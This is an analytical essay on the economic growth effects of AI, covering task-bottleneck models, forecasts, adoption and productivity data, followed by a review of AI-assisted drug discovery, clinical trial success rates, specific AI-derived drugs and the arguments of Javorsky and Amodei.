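Jones and Tonetti work out an extreme case in which AI makes some tasks unlimited and changes nothing else. They describe total output Y as a combination of the amounts Yᵢ of many tasks:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)

Each weight αᵢ reflects the importance of a task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0.5, a 10% rise in a task's relative price leads buyers to reduce its relative quantity by only about 5%. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so every task is essential.

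Suppose that a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all spending. In a competitive market, it also accounts for a share s of the sum on the right-hand side. If AI makes the group's output unlimited, its part of the sum shrinks to zero, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. The sum falls to 1 − s times its old value. Raising the sum to the power σ/(σ−1) gives output again, so output grows by a factor of

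(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, this equals 1/(1 − s), so output doubles when s is 50%. Similarly, very fast analysis roughly doubled the speed of the earlier example project, which was half analysis and half human review.

The formula assumes that workers and equipment stay where they are. But if software became free, programmers could move to other work. If all the inputs from the automated tasks moved to the remaining ones and worked equally well there, each remaining task would have 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs. That would multiply output by the same factor, bringing the total gain to a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5, this is the square of the formula's original result.

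The table gives the factor by which output grows in each case.

| Share of spending on the automated tasks | σ = 0.5, inputs stay | σ = 0.5, inputs move | σ = 0.3, inputs stay | σ = 0.3, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.68 | 26.8 |

Real economies probably fall between the two assumptions. A programmer can retrain as an electrician, but this takes time, and a data centre cannot look after a patient with dementia.

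According to the formula, an unlimited supply of one task that makes up 2% of the economy raises output by about 2%, however intelligent the system that supplies it. Both sides of the debate about limited AI can use this result, because it is a reason to doubt that either superintelligence in a few fields or a few excellent specialised systems would transform living standards.

The largest gains come from automating the last tasks. At σ = 0.5 with inputs staying in place, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 times its original level to 20 times. A rule that kept AI away from the last few tasks would therefore have little effect on output while people still did half the work, but could prevent most of the possible gain once machines did nearly everything else.

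### Software and office work

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to two examples, using σ = 0.3. One is software, which accounts for about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 2%.

Their other example is the automation of all cognitive work that someone could do remotely with a computer, which they assume accounts for a third of GDP. If AI could do an unlimited amount of this work, the formula gives a gain of about 19% (18% in their March 2026 draft). This AI could do much the same work as Amodei's powerful AI, except that he assumes his could also direct robots. A 19% gain is large for an economy, but it is roughly one year's growth in the scenario that Amodei wants poor countries to aim for.

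The gain would be larger if people changed jobs. Suppose that physical work and capital each account for another third of GDP, and that all cognitive workers moved into physical work and did it as well as the people already there. Physical labour would double, and at σ = 0.3 the total gain would rise from 19% to about 48%. This is optimistic about how easily people can change occupations, for example from accounting to nursing, but it shows that the fixed-input formula can understate the benefits considerably.

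The value of σ matters even more. If inputs stay in place, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 14% at σ = 0.25, by 50% at σ = 0.5 and by 238% at σ = 0.75. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, partly because a review of many studies found that average for substitution between capital and labour. Two more recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. All of these figures should overstate σ, since they include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. They are also based on past machines, which may be a poor guide to how people would use AI.

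Jones later reached almost the same result from different assumptions. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones's essay in the journal's summer 2026 issue puts cognitive labour at 50% of economic inputs instead of a third, and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19%. For a 50% share, the formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2 but 35% if σ is 0.3, so the agreement between the two calculations is not evidence that the figure is reliable.

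These examples measure a single jump in output. They leave out the possibility that AI would do research, discover better technologies and keep raising output year after year, which is what developers mainly expect from it.

### Jones and Tonetti's growth model

Jones and Tonetti build a model that includes research and in which automation leads to more automation. Higher output pays for more research, which produces ideas that improve machines faster than they improve people. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people at more tasks, so firms automate those tasks. Output rises again and pays for still more research. Automation speeds up research in the same way as other production, but the tasks that people still do limit both.

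Jones and Tonetti base the model on US history. Because no dataset recorded which tasks machines had taken over, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a general AI model that searches for and summarises sources, to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Combining these estimates with official statistics, they find that machines' productivity at their own tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

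They then calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Better tractors, for example, help only until food production no longer limits the economy. After that, growth has to come from machines that do other tasks.

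This history offers advocates of limited AI some encouragement, because machines that each do a narrow job, such as harvesters, welding robots and bookkeeping software, together took over much of the economy's work without any general intelligence. But this took more than 70 years, and income per person grew by only about 2% a year. It also suggests that improving AI only at what it already does would bring diminishing gains, and that a steady supply of systems for new tasks matters more.

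The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half the rate in those answers, the lower bound on the difference between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and the numbers preliminary.

They consider two main scenarios for the future. In the first, machines keep improving at the historical rate for the whole private business sector. Growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060. A real economy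 would run into limits that the model leaves out, such as land, so the infinity mainly means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

Jones and Tonetti also consider three scenarios for the last tasks, in which machines eventually do everything, people permanently keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. With the historical rate of improvement, the three paths look almost identical for 75 years. Afterwards, growth either explodes, stays moderate for a long time, or falls toward the 0.5% a year at which people improve. With the faster rate, the paths separate by the 2050s.

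So a rule that reserved a few essential tasks for people might barely reduce output for decades in the first scenario, but reduce it enormously within one working lifetime in the second. A rule that slowed the improvement of machines would reduce output sooner in either scenario. Annual growth in 2040 differs by more than seven percentage points between the two scenarios, entirely because machines improve at different rates.

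Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It combines how much new ideas improve machines, the share of income that goes to machines, and how much harder ideas become to find. If Φ is below 1, the feedback is too weak to sustain ever-faster growth, but if it is above 1, growth explodes unless people keep doing some tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 in the historical scenario and 2.06 in the computer scenario.

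A value of 0.95 is too close to 1 to settle the matter. In the January draft by Jones and Tonetti, even the historical calibration had feedback strong enough for explosive growth, yet output in 2060 was only 19% above the constant-growth path. The March draft weakened the feedback and lowered the 2060 figure to 13%. The forecast for the next few decades thus changed much less than the forecast for the distant future. The fast scenario has also changed, with its growth rate reaching 13% in Jones's slides from May 2026.

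### Objections to the model

The model treats AI as a continuation of earlier automation, and most critics start with that assumption. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that an economist could have written down the model's basic parts ten years earlier. He considers it a reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will persuade people who expect AI to be different.

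One of his objections is that the model assumes new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, when companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at whichever task was holding everything else back. If nursing became the main constraint, for example, a nursing robot would be very valuable. This incentive would weaken bottlenecks over time, although it does not guarantee that anyone will find a solution.

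Coey also points out that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that improves AI directly, as Shah and colleagues envisage. He suggests adding digital workers, who would relieve the shortage of human labour and could grow in number with investment in AI. He thinks AI may also make research more productive, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. People and AI could also do the difficult tasks together, so that better AI would make human workers more productive at them. This last possibility is the most favourable to limited AI, because it raises output without AI having to take over the whole task. Coey has not built a model with these features, and he admits that doing so would be much harder than proposing them.

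Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on a personal investment blog, accepts the weak-links argument but disputes how long the weak links will be tasks that need people. He expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and annual growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. Growth would then be limited by constraints such as energy. He reports that a later version of the model uses σ = 0.2 and reaches 13% growth by 2040, but argues that σ hardly matters once machines can do all the necessary work.

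He is right that the formula gives a large answer when s approaches 100%. But his date is weakly supported, because he infers it largely from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks and assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some of these tasks for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom.

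Other economists find faster growth even in models with bottlenecks. A literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model of connected fields of innovation in which growth can explode if automation advances fast enough. Theory permits both slow and explosive growth, so choosing between them requires evidence about the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti find this speed the hardest number to measure.

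### Estimates for the next ten years

Some economists have estimated what AI like today's will do within about a decade, rather than in the long run. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that it would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year with a range of 0.5 to 1.3 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 0.7% higher on Acemoglu's estimate and 5% to 14% higher on theirs.

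The disagreement is mostly about how many tasks AI can do profitably and how widely firms will adopt it. Acemoglu thinks most of the tasks AI could affect are low in value, too hard to automate reliably, or both. Aghion and Bunel start from a study of the tasks that GPT-4, a general model released in 2023, could do with additional software. They assume that firms will find a larger share of these tasks worth automating than Acemoglu does.

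Such estimates multiply several uncertain numbers, so moderate disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about the result. As a made-up example, suppose that AI can help with 20% of the economy's tasks, that firms find it worthwhile for a quarter of those, and that it cuts the cost of those tasks by 15%. The gain is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75% over the decade. If the three numbers are instead 40%, 60% and 30%, the gain is 7.2%, almost ten times as much, although none of them has changed by more than a factor of 2.4. The elasticity of substitution has little influence on changes this small.

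Both estimates cover the gains from limited AI, if that includes general assistants. They leave out the gains from more capable systems, so they cannot show what share of the possible benefits limited AI would deliver. They are also becoming dated. Acemoglu's doubts about reliability concerned 2024 models, and by early 2026, Jones notes, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human applicant on a two-hour programming exam at Anthropic. Aghion and Bunel expect the extra growth to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

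### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues surveyed four groups about AI's economic effects: 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026.

Respondents first gave their overall forecasts, then separate ones for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

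- **Slow progress:** AI assists people. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Some robots can unload a dishwasher.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. Driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive.
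- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It completes years of research in months or even days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

These levels describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly companies would use it.

Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance on average and the rapid one 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. But the median forecast for US economic growth was only 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters. Because the slow and moderate scenarios together have an 86% chance, the 2.5% forecast mostly reflects a world in which AI helps people or works alongside them.

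In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year in 2050. According to the summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, growth at that rate would bring the US economy to $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion it would reach with 2.5% growth. The economists are much less certain about this scenario, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050.

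The 25% difference is a rough estimate of how much economists think highly capable AI would add to more modest progress. It is an imperfect measure of what the economy would lose if AI were limited, because the overall forecast already includes a 14% chance of rapid progress, and a slow scenario that happens on its own differs from one that governments enforce. Few people expected double-digit growth, and the economists' reasons included an ageing population, conflict, shortages of chips and electricity, and the many years firms take to reorganise around a new technology.

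The survey closed before developers released the models of mid-2026, so respondents might now consider rapid progress more likely. That alone would have only a limited effect on the median forecast, because even economists who assumed rapid progress was certain expected only about one percentage point of additional growth. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would exist.

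The survey is good evidence that leading economists consider neither stagnation nor sudden, explosive growth the most likely outcome. It is weak evidence that they are right, because no economist has seen an economy with AI like that of the rapid scenario.

### Adoption and broad automation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed of adoption determines how quickly AI affects the economy. A laboratory may develop a new method in months, but companies still have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Tawil, in a review of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment, counts them among "the patient", who expect AI to change work gradually over several decades.

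Electricity is the usual precedent. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electrification took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the building and the work inside it. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) quoted the historian Paul David, who called this change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

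Specialised AI faces a similar obstacle. *AI and Scale* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco paper, models the spread of computer vision, which firms use to inspect products or read images. A firm must pay to train the system before using it, so a company that inspects a million parts benefits more than one that inspects a thousand. In the model, 23% of firms automate such tasks by 2035, but these firms employ 60% of all workers. Falling computing costs allow adoption to spread quickly among large firms, while many small ones never find it worthwhile.

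If adoption is the main constraint, relying on limited AI sacrifices little benefit in the near term, which fits Aguirre's point that people underuse current models. But adoption may depend on how capable and general the models are. A small workshop may not be able to afford its own inspection system, but it could use an assistant that needs no special training, or an autonomous agent that sets up the system itself. So slow adoption in the past doesn't prove that stronger models would spread as slowly.

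Writers at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argue that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the whole economy, with research contributing a smaller part. The bottleneck formula partly supports them. Research and development is only a few percent of US GDP, so even an unlimited amount would add only a few percent to output if it had only immediate effects. But unlike most other work, research can produce ideas that raise productivity in many industries for decades. The value of those ideas also depends on people and machines outside the laboratory that can put them to use.

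If Epoch AI's writers are right, limiting AI's generality could forfeit much of its economic value, because much of that value would lie in tasks too small to justify a specialised system. General assistants could do many of these tasks, and agents could take over whole jobs. But automating the whole economy also requires the most adoption, so its benefits would probably be the largest and the slowest to arrive. The Epoch AI writers' view of where the value lies is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the timing.

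Jones argues that the structure that delays AI's benefits can speed up its harms, since breaking one link is enough to disrupt a whole chain. Someone who used an AI programmer to attack the financial system wouldn't have to wait for thousands of firms to reorganise. This strengthens the case for limits while slow adoption keeps the benefits small, provided the limits prevent such attacks.

### Productivity data

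Productivity statistics could test these views but have not settled much so far. US output per hour of work grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by an average of 1.6% a year since then, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) by ITIF, a US think tank on technology policy. A gain of 0.07 points, as Acemoglu estimates, would be almost impossible to see in figures that fluctuate from year to year. If Aghion and Bunel's estimate is right and growth in output per hour rises by the same amount, it would reach between 2.1% and 2.9% a year, which statisticians should be able to notice if it lasted several years.

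In early 2026, evidence on gains to the wider economy was still thin. The International Center for Law & Economics' review *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (February 2026) found that research on AI and the wider economy relied mainly on models, with little data on actual output. Companies had only recently begun using AI on a large scale. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* predicts that any lasting effect will take years to appear in the data.

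A sustained increase in productivity that was largest in the industries using AI most would be much better evidence of AI's effect than a single year's figures. Productivity also rises when firms recover from a recession or stop employing their least productive workers, and optimists can attribute a weak year to slow adoption. To assess limited AI in particular, economists would also need to know whether the industries using AI most were using specialised systems, assistants or agents, which national productivity figures do not record.

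Even good productivity data would miss some of the promised benefits. GDP counts what people pay for, so it can leave out saved time and improvements in quality. It is also a poor measure of health. A cheap drug that gave everyone several more healthy years might add less to GDP than a popular new phone, although most people would value it far more. Conversable Economist suggests that better health and clean energy could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth. Both areas have bottlenecks too, such as clinical trials for new drugs, but the value of removing them does not depend on their share of GDP.

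## New medicines

AI has made drug design faster, but there is little evidence so far that it makes drugs more likely to work in patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and the trials account for most of the time and money needed to develop a drug. Supporters of limited AI and developers of advanced AI disagree about whether much more capable AI could change this.

### From target to approval

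A drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes the target's activity, then modify it so that it reaches the right part of the body and does little harm elsewhere. After tests in cells and animals, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to test the molecule in people. Phase 1 trials check its safety and dose in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials test for signs that it works, usually in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and the regulator then reviews the results.

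The table gives rough figures, which vary a lot between diseases.

| Stage | Time | Cost per candidate | Share that succeed | Where AI can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 3 to 6 years | Millions to tens of millions of dollars | A minority | Finding targets, designing molecules, predicting toxicity |
| Phase 1 | 1 to 2 years | Millions | 40% to 65% | Choosing doses |
| Phase 2 | 2 to 3 years | Tens of millions | About 40% | Choosing patients who are likely to respond |
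| Phase 3 | 3 to 4 years | Tens to hundreds of millions | 50% to 60%, including review | Recruiting patients, handling data |
| Review | About a year | A few million | Included in phase 3 | Drafting and checking documents |

The time for discovery comes from the review article *AI in Drug Discovery*, and the success rates for phases 1 and 2 come from another review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The other figures are approximate norms, and the phase 3 rate is the one that fits an overall success rate of 10% to 13%. The 10% figure comes from Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. The 13% figure comes from an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, whose author adds that the rate has not changed in decades.

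The same essay puts the average cost of an approved drug at more than $1 billion, while *Digital Alchemy*, a review of machine learning in drug discovery, mentions costs above $2.5 billion. Such estimates differ partly because only some include failed drugs and the cost of tying up capital for years. Cancer drugs are harder to develop than average. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the three phases take 10.8 years and cost $671 million on average for a cancer drug, and that fewer than 5% of candidates pass all three.

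### Speed and success rates

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, 4 for discovery and 8 for trials and review. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would reach patients in 8 years, a third less time. But the number of new drugs might not change. If companies can afford to test only 100 candidates a year and 10 succeed, they will still produce 10 drugs a year. If AI instead doubled the success rate without changing the timetable, the same trials would produce 20 drugs a year, at half the trial cost per approved drug.

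So far, AI companies have mostly reported savings in discovery time. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, reports in its article *AI Meets IPF* that it takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a molecule for human trials, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. If the company's figure is right, this would cut roughly one and a half to three years from the 12-year path.

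### Success rates of AI-derived drugs

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) examined the drugs of biotech companies built around AI in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, a review that summarises the results, they screened more than 100 companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023, 21 had succeeded, or about 87%, well above the usual 40% to 65%. Only 10 had phase 2 results, and 4 of those had succeeded, which is about normal.

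These success rates are very uncertain because they come from so few drugs. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 96% for phase 1 and from about 17% to 69% for phase 2. The true phase 2 rate for AI-derived drugs could therefore be less than half the usual rate or well above it.

"AI-discovered" is also a very loose label. Jayatunga and colleagues counted new molecules, vaccines and antibodies that AI had helped to find, molecules aimed at a target that AI had identified, and existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that these repurposed drugs made up most of the AI-derived pipeline before 2020 and about 15% of it by 2023. Researchers often already know a lot about a repurposed drug's safety, which makes phase 1 easier. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*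 adds that companies apply the label to anything from a single AI-assisted step to a fully AI-driven project, and that many of the results come from the companies' own announcements.

Nearly all of these projects began before general assistants were very useful in chemistry, so the results mainly concern specialised systems. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including how the body absorbs it and whether it is toxic, and AI seems good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived drugs involve familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems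 are less likely anyway.

Even an improvement limited to phase 1 would be useful. Taking the middle of the usual range, about 52 of every 100 candidates that enter trials pass phase 1, and about 21 of those pass phase 2. If 87 passed phase 1 and the phase 2 rate stayed at 40%, about 35 would reach phase 3, two-thirds more than before. This assumes that the additional drugs would do as well in later trials as the others, which nobody has shown.

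### Two promising drugs and several failures

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the furthest along of the prominent candidates. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which sold the drug to the Japanese company Takeda for $4 billion, had worked with Schrödinger, a software firm best known for simulating the physics of how molecules bind. Such simulation software is specialised, but only some people would call it AI.

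In two phase 3 trials, 71% and 69% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to Takeda (2026). The rates were 11% and 13% on a placebo, and 32% and 30% on apremilast, an existing pill. Side effects were also more common, with serious adverse events in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib and fewer than 1% on the placebo. In another phase 3 trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a pill that acts on the same protein, TYK2.

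The makers of Sotyktu, a drug already on the market, had shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can find new targets.

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scars build up in the lungs and make breathing steadily harder. Insilico's specialised AI systems analysed molecular data from patients' tissue and picked out TNIK, a protein that no approved drug for the disease targeted. They then generated and refined molecules that block it. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this work took about 18 months, compared with a typical 4 to 5 years.

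*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised phase 2a trial, a small early test of safety and possible benefit. In the trial, 71 patients at 21 sites in China received one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *Drug Discovery and Development* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common treatment-related reasons for stopping early.

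A difference of almost 120 millilitres would be valuable if it lasted. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the best result among three doses is likely to overstate the benefit, because chance helps decide which dose does best. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, and the researchers called for longer and larger trials. Insilico has announced plans for phase 3. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reports that a new drug will have trouble displacing two older ones, which are about to lose their patents and become cheaper.

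Other AI-derived drugs have failed or stalled. The British company Exscientia and its partner Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after phase 1, even though it appeared safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies drop drugs for many reasons, including competition and changes of strategy, so the decision does not necessarily mean the molecule was bad. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists three further setbacks. Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported limited efficacy for REC-994, Exscientia stopped work on another drug after a competitor's data suggested that its approach would not work well, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its workforce after its lead drug failed. All of these companies used specialised systems, and their difficulties resemble those of other drug companies.

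In September 2026, Takeda announced that the FDA had accepted its application for zasocitinib under priority review and aimed to decide in the first quarter of 2027. If the FDA approves it, many people will call it the first AI-designed drug. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out that any claim to be first depends on whose count is used, because the FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI. On the broadest definition, AI has already contributed to an approved treatment. In early 2020, BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022.

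### Javorsky's argument about cancer

Emilia Javorsky, a physician, directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that companies use the promise of a cure to justify a race toward superintelligence, and that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle to medical progress. She proposes asking of any problem whether insufficient intelligence is blocking a solution and, if so, whether current AI could already solve it. She thinks better data, better institutions and specialised tools would save lives sooner.

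Her first reason is that biology offers AI neither complete rules, as chess does, nor plenty of good examples. American hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing. She cites estimates that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so a model trained on published papers would learn many errors. In an interview for Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she says cancer research has no archive comparable to the one used to train AlphaFold, and the United States lacks even a national collection of the cancer images and genetic data that clinics already gather. She also says more than 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in people.

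The second reason is that cancer is complicated. A well-known list of the features that cancers share, the "hallmarks of cancer", grew from 6 in 2000 to at least 14 in 2022. Cells within a single tumour can differ. Patients also differ, so a drug that works very well in 30% of them may fail a trial that measures the average effect.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a trial needs about

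n = 16/d²

patients in each of two groups, where d is the average effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. If d is 0.8 in the patients who respond, a trial of responders alone needs 25 people per group. If only 30% of patients respond and the trial includes everyone, the average effect falls to about 0.24 and the trial needs about 280 people per group, 11 times as many. Someone who could predict which patients would respond could therefore rescue drugs that now fail. This takes good data, but it also takes skill at finding patterns in them, so the line between a data problem and an intelligence problem is less clear than Javorsky suggests.

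Third, she argues that intelligence can't shorten the time that medical research requires. Researchers could test COVID-19 vaccines quickly because infected people develop symptoms within days, and they could build on more than ten years of work on mRNA technology. But trials for cancer or Alzheimer's disease often have to follow patients for five or six years.

The last reason is money. Doctors use new antibiotics sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so manufacturers sell few of them. Javorsky's example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with a specialised AI system and described in 2020. She writes that it remains unavailable because antibiotics are unprofitable and "not because the science failed". But the published tests involved cells and mice, and by her own figures most such results do not carry over to people. Halicin is therefore better evidence that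 trials lack funding than that patients have lost a cure.

Some of her statistics are also weak. She writes that cancer mortality and drug approvals have stayed largely flat while medical knowledge has grown exponentially. But the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, and the FDA now approves around 50 new drugs a year, about twice as many as in the 2000s. If medical knowledge doubled every 73 days, as she estimates, there would be 32 times as much after a year, so the estimate cannot be a measure of what scientists understand. It may be a count of publications, which can increase without ideas getting better.

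She also compares the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. But investors who stopped funding data centres would not necessarily fund cancer research instead. She says that simulating one human body for a week would take longer than the age of the universe, but this matters little because AI may not need such a simulation. AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold without simulating every atom, and AI might find similar shortcuts elsewhere.

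These errors do not affect her main argument about trials and incentives. But they weaken the evidence that more intelligence would add little, because medicine has been improving and she has not shown how much of that improvement came from better ideas.

### Amodei's argument for tenfold faster discovery

Amodei accepts many of the same obstacles. He says even very capable AI is limited by the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, the laws of physics, and human constraints such as laws and unwillingness to change habits. He thinks these would severely limit AI at first, but it would gradually find ways around many of them, for example by inventing laboratory methods to replace slow animal experiments.

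He imagines AI as an autonomous agent that works as a virtual biologist, designing experiments and inventing new ways to measure living things. He thinks sceptics are wrong to imagine it as a tool for analysing data.

His forecast rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, which is how he gets 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

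He gives several reasons to think that talent is the constraint:

- The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many discoveries could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.
- Successful projects often began cheaply, without much support.
- Many discoveries do not depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

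The last point is a good reason to expect gains from many AI researchers, provided there are enough laboratories to test their ideas. The others are less convincing. Scientists who make one famous discovery find it easier to get money and good colleagues, which helps them make the next. In 1990, CRISPR was one of many bacterial curiosities, most of which led nowhere, and its importance is obvious only in hindsight. If good projects went without support, better funding decisions might have helped as much as greater intelligence. Amodei's tenfold estimate is an informed guess by someone who has worked in biology, and no experiment has tested it.

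Agents in use today do more modest work. In February, Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reported that both institutes were using agents based on Anthropic's general model, Claude, to analyse and annotate data and coordinate projects. This can save scientists time, but it is much less than running a research programme.

Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because many drugs barely work. The formula above supports him, since a drug with four times the effect needs only one-sixteenth as many patients to show that it works. Regulators also have faster procedures for drugs with large benefits, and they authorised the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within about nine months. He thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

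That is plausible for an infection, but much less so for a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, because researchers have to wait to see who develops it. Even if a drug has large benefits, researchers have to test it on many people to find rare harms. They need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000. Regulators can more easily accept the risk of an undetected side effect in a drug for a fatal cancer than in a pill that healthy people would take for decades.

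### What intelligence could change and what it could not

Greater intelligence could help most in choosing drug targets. Most drugs fail in phase 2 because acting on the target does not help patients enough, and better predictions could prevent many of those failures. In *F Cancer*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus agrees with Javorsky about incentives and biological complexity, and dismisses as deluded Amodei's hope of doubling the human lifespan within about a decade. But he thinks Javorsky underrates how far AI still is from understanding biology. He quotes David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says general models aren't particularly good at biology and chemistry because they learned from human language.

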